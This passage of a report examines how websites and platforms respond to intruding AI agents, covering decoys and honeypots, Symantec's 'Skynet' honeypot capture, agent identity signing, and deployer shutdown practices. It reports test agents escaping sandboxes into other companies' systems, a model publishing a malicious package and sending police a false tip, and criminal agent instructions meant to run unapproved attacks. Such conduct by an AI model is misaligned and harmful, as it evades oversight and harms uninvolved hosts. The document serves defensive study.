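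Before reopening, the host has to close the route the agent used. Agents will probably try it again, as organisations in India found when stray test agents reused the same exposed credential. If the permanent repair isn't ready, the host can add a temporary rule that blocks requests like the agent's. Fastly recommends naming an owner and a review date for each rule, since people forget temporary measures. A cautious host would also hire testers to try the old route before reopening, then restore one service at a time.

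### Roth's case for reaching less

Every step so far takes place after the agent is inside. Florian Roth thinks hosts should put more of their effort into leaving less for an agent to find, which he calls "defensive minimalism". According to Help Net Security, he argues that skilled human attackers are scarce and used to concentrate on valuable targets, so everybody else faced only crude automated scans. A small firm with an odd, badly maintained system was fairly safe because nobody competent would spend a week on it.

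Computing time is cheap, so an agent can spend that week going through a company's in-house applications, old programming interfaces, forgotten web addresses, archived versions of its website and the full history of its code. Obscurity no longer protects anyone, and Roth doesn't expect faster detection to make up for that, because people still need time to decide. He concludes that companies should have to justify every open port, plug-in, long-lived credential and connection to a supplier, and should withdraw some services altogether.

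Daniel Fabian, who leads Google's red teams (staff who attack the company's own systems to test them), shares much of this view. In IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI*, a German report on a visit to Google, he says that security through obscurity is finished and that an agent may reach its goal before an analyst opens the alert. The number of frameworks in use also supports this view. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch has counted 10,848 services running them on 8,105 machines, although some users may be legitimate testers.

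Roth's advice is limited in a shared environment because users have to be able to reach it. A model hub has to accept uploads from strangers, but it can reduce what the program that processes an upload can reach, so that a malicious file exposes one nearly empty machine and not the credentials for a whole cluster. Roth says that minimalism doesn't replace patching, strong logins and offline backups.

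Minimalism also suits a host that can't tell one kind of agent from another. Neither a criminal's agent nor a stray one can use a service that has been removed, and nobody has to make an urgent decision. People who used the service lose it, but the host can give them notice, which it can't do when it isolates a machine in an emergency.

### Canaries and honeypots

A host that practises minimalism still has to detect whatever gets in. A canary is a planted file, password or address that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so any use of it raises an alarm. The host might put a fake administrator password in a configuration file and watch for anyone trying to log in with it. The host doesn't need to recognise the intruder's technique or the flaw that let it in. A honeypot applies the same idea to a whole system, which the host builds to be attacked so that it can observe and delay the attacker.

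*CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that CISA recommended decoys in September. The Irish agency expects agent frameworks to run into decoys because, for now, they are fast and methodical and put speed before stealth. SANS goes further, claiming that an agent issuing thousands of commands will set off a canary within the first hour, while a careful human will not trigger it.

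In June 2026, the security company Horizon3 published a comparison of how often AI models and human hackers fall for decoys. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that the 21 models tested, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, fell for them 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. For some of the most advanced models, the rate was above 90%. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, explains that models learn from public material on hacking, in which a file of login details is worth opening, and know little about what a real company's network looks like inside.

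If the 78.5% rate applied independently to each decoy, an agent would get past two of them about 5% of the time, and a human would do so about 40% of the time. The true figure for agents is probably higher, because an agent that recognises one decoy is likely to recognise the next. Horizon3 also has a commercial interest in the subject. The test is good evidence that decoys worked against the models of early 2026, but weaker evidence about today's models, because developers have released stronger ones since June.

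A second test suggests putting the decoys inside the system. Ensign InfoSecurity reported in August that all ten advanced models it tried broke into its test system, a task it called trivial, but at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. Decoys on the inside would have caught the models at their slowest stage, though this too may change with newer models.

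A decoy is useful only if someone responds to its alerts. SANS reports that the defenders in the July intrusion said they should have had decoys in place. But if a decoy's alert had been given the same low priority as the others that weekend, it would probably have gone unanswered too.

### Symantec's "Skynet" honeypot

Honeypots can also show the host what an agent has been told to do. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an AI model left open to the internet without a password. The decoy had no working model behind it, and it recorded whatever visitors sent without running any of their commands.

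Criminals look for such models to use at the owner's expense. One group mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete working instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the request defined about 74 tools, including scanners for finding targets, attacks on common web software, and controls for a network of infected machines. A section that the operators called "Skynet" mode allowed the model to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Other passages presented password theft as routine programming work and banned words such as "illegal" from the model's replies.

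Symantec obtained this agent's instructions, which normally stay with the deployer, because the agent was meant to use its victim's model, and that model can't plan an attack without the instructions. The same method won't reveal the instructions of an agent that brings its own model, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans for open models, attempts to use stolen keys, and searches for exposed configuration files, so the total isn't a count of attacks by agents. A day after the instructions arrived, a different address sent a request for the model to decode and run a hidden script. The script would have installed software for mining cryptocurrency and seems to have been written for camera servers. A filter that blocked only the first address would have missed the second request.

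TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* calls the campaign widespread but says Symantec gives no number of attackers or victims. According to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, a Russian summary, Symantec has no evidence that anyone has used the tool in large real attacks. The decoy ran nothing, so the case shows what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how well it would have done it.

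### Tarpits and decoy text

A tarpit is a system that wastes an intruder's time, such as by answering very slowly or offering an endless series of fake folders. A conventional scanner caught in one loses only time, but an agent also uses up processing, because its model has to read each page before choosing what to do next. In advice dated 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends traps partly because they use up an agent's time and its limited number of attempts.

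The attacker may not be the one paying, though. The operators in the Symantec case meant to run their agent on strangers' models, so a tarpit would have added to an innocent company's bill. A tarpit wastes the attacker's time more dependably, but if twenty agents are exploring a network and it holds one of them, the other nineteen are still free. Tarpits are most useful for gaining a few minutes while the host isolates machines and revokes credentials.

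Decoy text is aimed at the model itself. A model processes the contents of a file in much the same way as its instructions, and may mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and a defender can too, for example by planting a file that says the task is complete and the agent should stop. The UK agency recommends the much more modest precaution of writing error messages that give an agent nothing it could use to plan its next step.

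*The Cost of Understanding*, a study from April 2026, tested a related defence. Engineers at Elastic Security Labs wrote programs that were deliberately hard for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse. The tricks that worked gave the model more text than it could handle at once, exhausted its budget, or exploited its tendency to take shortcuts. They took little effort to make. However, the model was analysing programs at leisure, not attacking a network, and Anthropic has since replaced it with stronger models. The experiment supports the idea that a defender can exhaust a model's resources, but it doesn't show that a planted sentence will make an attacking agent leave.

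Decoy text may become less effective over time. Developers want their models to ignore instructions hidden in the material they read, because such instructions endanger ordinary customers, and each improvement also makes an attacker's agent harder to disrupt this way. Decoy text that turns an agent against its operator's own machines, rather than just stopping it, also raises the legal question of whether defenders may strike back.

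### When traps catch the wrong agent or none

Harmless agents can set off traps. A customer's assistant may follow a hidden link that no human would see, and an employee's own AI tool may open a decoy file while it searches a shared folder. The UK agency's answer is to put traps only where no legitimate user would go. This is harder now that legitimate users send agents, which go to more places than people do.

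The host can treat opening a decoy differently from using it. An agent that reads a decoy file of passwords may be reading everything, so the host might only investigate. An agent that tries one of the passwords on a server has attempted to enter without permission. On the first view, the host should contain that agent even if it belongs to a respectable laboratory, because the agent would have done the same with a real password.

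Traps need upkeep as well. Zeltser, a long-standing supporter of deception, writes in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* that companies have treated it as optional through several waves of enthusiasm, mainly because it was one more thing to maintain. He suggests adding decoys to projects that already have a team's attention, such as work on passwords or on dividing up the network. In ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, Woollacott reports that 121 organisations took part in the UK agency's trials of deception tools, and that the results were positive but came with a warning about a false sense of security.

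Attackers may also learn to avoid traps. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve, and Antani concedes that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that defenders will have to keep changing their deceptions as the frameworks change. Traps for agents already miss some attackers. Fabian observes that spies tend to avoid noisy agents because they would lose expensive tools and access if discovered, while extortion gangs will accept less precision in exchange for speed.

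Defenders still have one advantage, since they know which passwords on their network are fake and the agent has to find out. An agent can check each password before using it, but the checks take time and may be noticeable. If avoiding decoys slows an agent down, the host has longer to cut it off.

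## Second view: agents should identify themselves

On the second view, a host can respond sensibly only if well-behaved agents carry proof of who is responsible for them. The host can then admit those agents on its own terms and give the rest less access. Containment suits an agent that has stolen an administrator's password, but most automated visitors have done nothing like that. Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up web traffic, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) gives the automated share of requests as 57.4%. A site that treated all these visitors as intruders would turn away many customers.

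### Tying an agent to a person or organisation

Chan and colleagues call the central idea identity binding. Somebody first verifies the identity of a person or company, then links that identity to an agent or to its actions. For example, a phone call from an agent could carry the identity of whoever controls the agent. The link can include more than one party, such as the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work, and an insurer that has accepted some of the liability.

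Without such a link, one person can pose as many people by launching anonymous agents, for instance to swing an online vote. The lack of a link also hinders honest business. Chan and colleagues point out that people get into strangers' cars because a ridesharing company has checked the drivers, and a shop may likewise deal with an agent more readily if it knows whom to pursue when something goes wrong. The link could also be evidence that an agent made a contract on a particular person's behalf.

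Existing logins already link some agents to the people they act for. A bank has to verify its customers' identities, so it can trace an agent that uses a customer's account back to that customer. Many other sites have only a pseudonym for each user, and two agents that deal with each other have no comparable login.

A name at the point of entry may not be enough when a task passes through several systems. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Saadé (2026) recommend recording where an agent came from, what it had permission to do and the context in which it ran, so that investigators could reconstruct how authority passed from one agent to the next. They also want hosts to be able to withdraw permission when an agent's behaviour or the risk changes. They based these recommendations on interviews and workshops,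 and nobody has yet tested them at scale.

Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols that carry internet traffic, has joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, a group building an open identity layer for agents (The Next Web, *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*). In its announcement, Innovation Labs (2026) argues that the internet has no durable way to establish who stands behind an agent. Its parent company, Identity Digital, proposes to issue "Birth Certificates for AI Agents" through the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. Cerf did not write the proposal. Domain Name Wire (2026) notes that GoDaddy and other domain companies are promoting the same approach, which would presumably benefit them commercially.

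### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a more modest scheme that some websites already use. Sites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their network address and by the name they give, which anyone can copy. In the draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) propose that bots sign their requests instead. The deployer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can use it to check a signature but not to produce one.

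Take the library that lets automated visitors use its catalogue if they identify themselves. Suppose a company called Folio runs an agent that compiles bibliographies. Folio publishes its public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website. At 10:00 the agent asks the library for its page on medieval maps, and adds three lines to the request:

- the address where Folio publishes its keys
- a list of the parts of the request that the agent signed, with the time of signing, the expiry time (10:05, say) and the key it used
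- the signature itself

The agent must sign the line that gives Folio's address, together with either the name of the site it is visiting or the full address of the page. It can also sign the type of request. If it uploads a text, the signature covers that text only if the agent computes a short code from it and signs the code too.

The library's server reads Folio's address, fetches the file over an encrypted connection, finds the right key and checks the signature against the request it received. It can keep a copy of the file for later requests. If the signature is valid, the library applies its own policy, such as 30 searches a minute and no access to readers' accounts. Folio and the library need no earlier agreement, and Folio doesn't need anybody's approval to publish a key.

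The library now knows that somebody who holds Folio's key signed the request, and Meunier and Major claim no more than that. A valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether it has permission to do what it is asking. Folio might be a respected publisher or a name that somebody registered last week. But the library can recognise Folio when it returns, so it can record Folio's conduct and limit or block it.

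A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a file in which a deployer states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. If Folio's file listed ten requests a minute but Folio sent a thousand, the library would have good reason to slow it down and ask why.

### Expired, missing and stolen signatures

The library can receive much the same request in other conditions:

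| What the library receives | Result of the check | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The signed request at 10:01 | Verified | Apply the policy for Folio |
| The same request at 10:20 | Invalid, because the signature has expired | Ask for a fresh signature |
| A request with no signature | Nothing to check | Apply the policy for unknown visitors |
| A signed request, but Folio's key file is unreachable and the library has no copy | Unverified | Treat the visitor as unknown and try the file again later |
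| A signature that a thief copied and sent at 10:03 | Verified, unless the library checks for reuse | Reject it if the library has seen it before |
| A new signature made with Folio's stolen private key | Verified | Apply the policy for Folio until its conduct or a warning gives reason to stop |

An expired signature can have an innocent cause, such as a slow computer clock. The library can refuse the request and ask for a new signature, which an honest agent can supply at once.

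Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, because most web requests have none. The library can't infer from it that the visitor is a machine, let alone a hostile one. They add that their protocol gives hosts no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. This seems to contradict the second view, but a host can withhold something from a visitor without thinking it dangerous. Libraries lend books only to people with a card, without suspecting everyone else of theft. It would be a mistake, though, to contain an agent or report it to the police merely because it didn't sign its requests.

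What a thief can do with a copied signature depends on what the agent signed. If it signed only the library's name, the thief can open any page in the catalogue until 10:05. If it signed the page address as well, the thief can only request the page on medieval maps again. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which could still leave a thief most of a day to use a copied one. A host can demand a one-time number in each signature and reject repeats, but it then has to keep track of the numbers already used.

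Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, wrote to an internet standards mailing list that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared the signatures might not be secure enough. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would fail on any other connection. Meunier and Major's draft doesn't require this. They want signatures to stay valid when intermediary machines forward a request, and a signature tied to one connection presumably wouldn't.

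A stolen private key is much worse, because the thief can sign new requests that will all pass. Folio's only remedy is to remove the key from its file, and each host goes on accepting the key until its own copy of the file expires. In Meunier and Major's example, a copy lasts a day, so if the library fetched the file at 09:00 and Folio removed the key at 10:00, the thief could keep using the catalogue until 09:00 the next morning. The protocol gives Folio no way to warn the library sooner, so somebody would have to contact the library another way. After the credential thefts at Hugging Face and in India, hosts should expect keys to be stolen, which makes a signature alone a poor basis for any permission that a thief could use to do serious damage within a day.

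### The standard and its use in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. The group planned to submit its specifications for approval by April 2026 and an operating guide by August. In early September, the group's public page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, listed no document against any of these deadlines. On 1 September the group had adopted Meunier and Major's text as its own draft, which commits the group to working on the text but doesn't make it a standard. The format has changed during drafting, and some agents still send an older version.

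Some companies already use signatures to verify bots. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes how the company checks signatures on its own servers before a request reaches the customer's website. The customer then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block each verified bot. Free plug-ins let Apache and Caddy web servers check signatures themselves. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports that by November 2026 Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had more than 800 entries and was receiving around 50 applications a week. These figures show interest from deployers but don't measure how much traffic is signed.

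Cloudflare has also found that it needs to check what recognised bots do, because identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces a system that monitors whether verified bots respect a website's robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch, and a standard reply meaning "too many requests". A bot's record of obeying both is probably a better guide to its future conduct than its name.

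The scheme covers only part of a shared environment. The working group's charter limits the scheme to websites that mainly serve people. It excludes programming interfaces, protocols other than HTTP, and methods for detecting bots that don't sign their requests. The agents that moved between Hugging Face's internal clusters would not have faced such a check unless the company had built its own.

### The user behind the agent

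Folio's signature does not reveal which scholar is using the agent. This is a problem when thousands of people share one agent, because the site sees only the intermediary, as Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains. Biometric Update retells the company's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

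In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID proof of personhood, proposed a remedy called Trusted Agent Delegation. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that it includes a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account behind a shared agent. A railway could use this code to slow down one passenger's assistant without banning everyone who uses the same product, and without learning the passenger's name from it. The railway would have to trust the deployer to always send the same code for the same passenger, since a dishonest deployer could give an abusive user a new one.

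Shops need still more information, because a customer may deny having authorised a purchase. Akamai (2026) announced in June that it was working with Skyfire and Experian on "Know Your Agent", a framework that links an agent to the platform it runs on and the person it represents. It is also working with Visa on a protocol for authenticating agents that make payments.

The public seems to expect the deployer to answer for fraud, regardless of who the user was. Biometric Update cites a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud prevention firm SEON, in which 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible. If the public does expect this, a signature that identifies only the deployer already gives a site the most important name.

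### When the agent does not cooperate

Intruders seldom identify themselves, so hosts also have to infer who they are from what they can observe, starting with the network address. A host can look up the name registered for an address and check that the name leads back to the same address, which is one way to confirm that a search engine's crawler is genuine. For an agent on a rented machine, the address leads only to the cloud company. The host can then ask the company, but the answer may be misleading. In the Hugging Face case, even a prompt reply from Modal would have pointed to another victim.

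Timing and regularity can suggest that a visitor is a machine. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) mentions a high volume of requests, short gaps between them, and attempts to retrieve an entire site, but doesn't estimate how often these signs are wrong. An office whose staff share one address may produce a high volume of requests, while an agent that uses an ordinary browser and opens one page at a time may show none of the signs. The signs also don't distinguish an AI agent from a simple script, which may well be faster and more regular because an agent pauses while its model decides what to do.

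Horizon3's results allow a comparison of how AI models and human hackers react to decoys. If a host were equally likely to face either, the results would imply that an intruder that took the bait was an AI model about 68% of the time. Taking the bait is a useful clue alongside others, but it leaves about a one-in-three chance that the intruder is human, and it doesn't help establish who sent the intruder.

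Credential use is more informative when it is unusual for the account. If an account that only runs nightly backups starts searching for passwords at noon, somebody has probably stolen its credential or changed its program. The host then knows which account to suspend. The account's owner may be another victim, but can still help, for example by working out where the credential leaked and what else it gives access to.

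Hosts increasingly use AI to put such clues together, as Hugging Face did when it detected the July intrusion. A model can connect a strange login with an unusual download more quickly than a tired analyst can. But it works from the same logs, so it can't identify the deployer if the name isn't in them. Some of the text in those logs also comes from the intruder, which exposes the model to prompt injection. Hugging Face's success is a single case, so it can't be used to calculate how often such a system raises a false alarm or misses an intrusion. The rate of false alarms matters a great deal on a busy site, where nearly all visitors are legitimate.

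### Privacy and anonymous credentials

Signing reduces privacy, because a site can recognise the same signer whenever it returns. Meunier and Major accept this for companies. They advise against tying a key to an individual, because sites could then track that person, and suggest a different protocol for deployers who want their agents to remain anonymous. Chan and colleagues would keep the name from the public and suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it.

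Rescorla and Barnes would hide the deployer's name from the website. In their design, a deployer registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether deployers meet its published conditions, such as being a registered company or paying $100. The agent then gives the website a zero-knowledge proof that this anchor has vetted its deployer. The proof reveals nothing else, including which of the anchor's clients the deployer is.

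In return, the website issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests. The proof includes a code that stays the same for one site over a set period, so an agent can't use a single registration to collect a second allowance from that site. The website can therefore stop a bot that makes too many requests without knowing who owns it.

But the website can't block a particular deployer, audit its behaviour or link one visit to the next. Rescorla and Barnes concede that some abuses, such as trying out lists of stolen passwords, become harder to detect, and that a bot can obtain several credentials where registration is cheap and easy. They also warn that their draft has not yet had much security analysis. For a host dealing with an intrusion, the main drawback is that even the anchor can't tell which client made a given request, so a court could not obtain the name, whereas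 it could under Chan and colleagues' arrangement.

The better design probably depends on what the agent is trying to do. An anonymous credential is enough for reading a public catalogue, where the most likely harm is too much traffic. A model hub that accepts uploads from strangers needs to be able to find the agent's deployer afterwards. A website could accept both designs for different purposes. The IETF group scheduled 40 minutes for each at its July 2026 meeting.

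### Power for gatekeepers

Anyone can publish a key, but it is of little use unless websites accept it. Many sites leave that decision to a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, whose default settings can determine which agents get in. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026, new domains on its network would by default block agents and crawlers that collect training data, but not search crawlers, on pages that carry advertisements. Cloudflare reasons that advertisements are a sign that the owner wants human visitors. Owners can change the setting, though many will probably never look at it.

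Cloudflare also employs one of the draft standard's two authors, runs a large directory of known bots, and leads the coalition behind the hashed user ID. Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed. None of this is improper, but a small deployer that Cloudflare turned away might lose access to many websites at once.

Supporters of signing can reply that the older methods favoured large companies even more. Meunier and Major point out that a dedicated block of network addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to set up, and may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. A domain name and a key cost very little. Under its IETF charter, the working group must also avoid architectural bottlenecks and address the effects on the web's openness.

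Rescorla and Barnes want several independent anchors, like the organisations that issue certificates for encrypted websites. But they also want bots to need only a few credentials, which is simplest if there are only a few anchors, and those anchors would be gatekeepers too. The objection therefore applies less to signatures than to any small group of companies that decides whose signatures count. Published criteria and a right of appeal would partly answer it.

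### Criminals, stray agents and slow adoption

Criminals can ignore the scheme or abuse it. They can register a domain, publish a key, sign valid requests and move to a new domain when hosts block the old one. Meunier and Major acknowledge this, and say their protocol is for honest clients that want hosts to recognise them. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes anchoring each agent's identity in hardware, which would make it harder for one person to create thousands of identities. This is one individual's proposal. A criminal who takes over somebody else's machine might also acquire its identity.

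Identification could still help against criminals indirectly. If most honest agents signed, the host could concentrate on a smaller group of unknown visitors. Chan and colleagues compare this to web browsers, which warn users about sites that lack encryption. A similar warning about unsigned agents would be useful only after most honest deployers signed. A host that restricted every unsigned visitor today would restrict nearly everyone, including people.

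Adoption is slow because deployers gain little from signing until hosts reward it, and hosts can't offer much reward until enough deployers sign. Commercial pressure may persuade deployers to sign. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says that many sites have locked agents out, so a company whose customers want to use its agent on those sites has a reason to identify it.

Agents that have got out of a test are a harder case, because their deployers are respectable but don't know that the agents have reached anyone else's systems. When Google's and Anthropic's models reached real companies through a mistaken internet connection, the hosts could have identified the right laboratory the same day if the agents' web requests had been signed. But a laboratory that believes its test is offline has no obvious reason to sign anything, so its systems would have to sign all outgoing requests automatically.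 Even that would not have identified the agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes in July, because they reached Hugging Face through other people's machines and accounts.

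## Third view: the deployer must stop its own agent

A host can disconnect a machine or revoke a password, but the model that chooses the agent's commands usually runs on somebody else's computers, so the agent can try again by another route. The deployer can end the run. People who hold the third view therefore place the main duty on the deployer. They think that once the host has protected its own systems, its main task is to reach whoever can switch the agent off.

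Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes this point about the July intrusion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The agents' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have unplugged those computers as a last resort. Hugging Face could not shut the agents down this way, and the attack had begun to fade as runs ended at OpenAI, before Hugging Face intervened.

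Prevention also takes less work at the source. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on this year's test failures, notes that the testing firm Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying fault in one test scenario. Correcting that fault beforehand would have protected every organisation that agents reached through it. Without that correction, each organisation had to keep the agents out by itself.

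However, the deployer can stop its agent only if it knows the agent is somewhere it should not be. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any moment that weekend, but it did not know they were at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not know whom to call.

### Keeping agents in

NIST, NSA and CISA published the fullest account of a deployer's duties, a set of ten voluntary practices, on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA, a news site, quotes CISA as saying the practices are particularly for organisations handling unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

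The first four practices concern preparation and detection. NIST, NSA and CISA advise deployers to give each agent only the access its task needs and to route its network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved addresses. Deployers should also limit communication between agents to intended channels, which would have kept the July agents from sharing their discoveries. The agencies single out any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. Senior managers should accept the risk before a run starts.

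According to National Law Review, deployers should monitor the model, the software around it, the machines and the network while the agent is running. They should plant canaries outside the agent's permitted area and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. They should also treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor, which may itself be a language model that hidden instructions could mislead.

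### Shutting down the run

The sixth practice matters most to a host that already has an agent in its systems. The agencies want deployers to shut down the affected trajectory (one agent's run) automatically and to pause similar agents. The deployer should then revoke the credentials the agent obtained, rebuild compromised environments, and remove back doors and hidden communication channels. The Vanguard USA adds that shutdown policies should cover cases where controls fail, or where monitors break down or someone tampers with them. An agent would then stop when its deployer could no longer see what it was doing.

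An automatic shutdown rule removes a decision that people can get wrong. It would have stopped the suspicious run that OpenAI's responders let continue in June, and somebody would then have needed a reason to restart it.

Pausing similar agents is just as important when they share methods and stolen credentials, as they did in July. But the deployer has to decide which agents count as similar. Pausing every agent that runs on the same model may halt tens of thousands of harmless runs, but if the deployer pauses only those that show the same behaviour, it may miss others that are about to. A reasonable rule would be to pause every agent that had the same faulty task or could have exchanged messages with the one that escaped.

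A person should also have a switch, in case the automatic one fails. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that companies should be able to turn off a model's network access manually during risky tests (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*). She would go further and have engineers travel to a data centre and plug in directly, instead of running such tests in the cloud.

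Stopping an agent does not remove what it left behind. When the Anthropic model published a malicious package, ending its run would not have removed the package from the machines that had downloaded it. A host has to search its own systems for footholds even after the deployer reports that the agent has stopped.

The seventh practice covers restarting. Before restarting, the deployer should rebuild from versions it has verified, check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. A replay of OpenAI's incident of 5 July might not have revealed the different route that agents found three days later, so the deployer also needs testers who look for new routes.

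If the incident happened during training, penalising the model only when a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask for recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

### The deployer's records

Under the fifth practice, the deployer keeps the model's weights, the test environment, the sandbox and network logs, and a record of any actions its controls rejected. The rejected actions may show what the agent was trying to do, but they never reached the host's systems, so the host can learn about them only from the deployer. The logs should include exact times so that the host can match the deployer's transcript with its own login records.

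The agencies also want people to verify the key facts. They want any AI that cross-checks those facts to come from a different model family, presumably because a closely related model could share the weaknesses of the one under investigation.

These records are sensitive. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621 (announced in NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the private information in them. The transcripts of the July agents, for example, probably contain credentials from several victims, so OpenAI would have to remove the other victims' secrets before giving one victim a copy.

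### Reports from outsiders

A host that suspects an agent came from a particular laboratory needs someone there who will respond. As part of the second practice, the agencies advise deployers to set up channels so that people can report control incidents and affected outsiders can send information. An outside report has already helped at least once, when a researcher's findings led OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about the agents' visit in May.

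Without a good reporting channel, an organisation can miss warnings, as CISA did. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found the agency's cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine warning emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter asked about it. The agency admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

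In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to publish contact details in a security.txt file, a standard text file on an organisation's website, and to keep security reports separate from customer support. Both measures would also suit reports about agents. The agencies suggested acknowledging reports within two or three business days. That would be much too slow for an intrusion like July's, which spread within a day. A laboratory that runs hacking tests at weekends needs someone on duty who can take a call and stop a test.

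That person also needs a way to verify who is calling, since a competitor might make a false report to halt a test, or a criminal might ask for transcripts. A simple check is to call the host back on a published number.

Hosts also need to be easy to reach. SC Media's account implies that Anthropic failed to contact some of the organisations its models had entered. Two of those it reached had not noticed anything.

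### Telling hosts and the government

The eighth practice is the duty to warn affected parties and share records with them. These parties include organisations that the agent only passed through, so in July the duty would have covered Modal's customer as well as Hugging Face.

Under the ninth practice, the deployer first makes any reports the law requires, such as those to CISA. It then voluntarily tells NIST's and NSA's AI centres about the incident or near-miss, focusing on what the agent did without instruction and why. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, similarly distinguishes formal reports, which go to a designated authority after a qualifying incident, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments aimed at prevention.

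Reporting to government could also help hosts find deployers. If a host reported an unknown intruder and a laboratory reported an escaped agent to the same agency, the agency could compare the two reports. The match would no longer depend on the host going public, as it did in July. The tenth practice asks deployers to publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate, which would also give hosts a chance to recognise an agent from its deployer's account.

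Laboratories do not have to follow the ten practices, but the lawyer Frances Green, writing in National Law Review, expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

### Hosts that hear late

Ariel Parnes, co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices neglect the victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he points out that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. None of the victims he lists, including Australia's Medicare portal, was doing either when an agent arrived. Parnes counts about 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at over 80. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

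Parnes is right about the intended audience, although he acknowledges that the agencies tell laboratories to notify victims. His figures on delay are more worrying:

- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.
- A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days.
- Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had entered three companies in May.

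Only the Australian figure measures how long a victim waited for a warning. The Philadelphia figure is the time until somebody noticed the tip, and Google may have warned the three companies well before it confirmed the incidents. Parnes also works for a company that sells security services, so his figures need checking against the laboratories' own records. If his figures are right, faster notification would solve only part of the problem. Even if laboratories had to warn victims within a day of discovery, the warning in Philadelphia would not have come until about day 73.

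A late warning may reach the host after the relevant logs have been deleted. Parnes gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs, so a host warned on day 84 has six days to save the records, and one warned after four months has probably lost them. A host that kept its login and permission records for a year would still have them in either case.

Parnes also advises hosts to rely on records that the agent could not have written. The agencies ask laboratories to monitor the model and the computers it runs on. But an agent acts on a host through accounts, tokens and permissions, and the host's systems record their use. The host should check an agent's description of its own actions against those records. Parnes adds that the laboratory is to revoke only the credentials it controls, which leaves the host to revoke the rest.

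Hosts may get some guidance from NIST. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines.

### Whom to call when the deployer is unknown or silent

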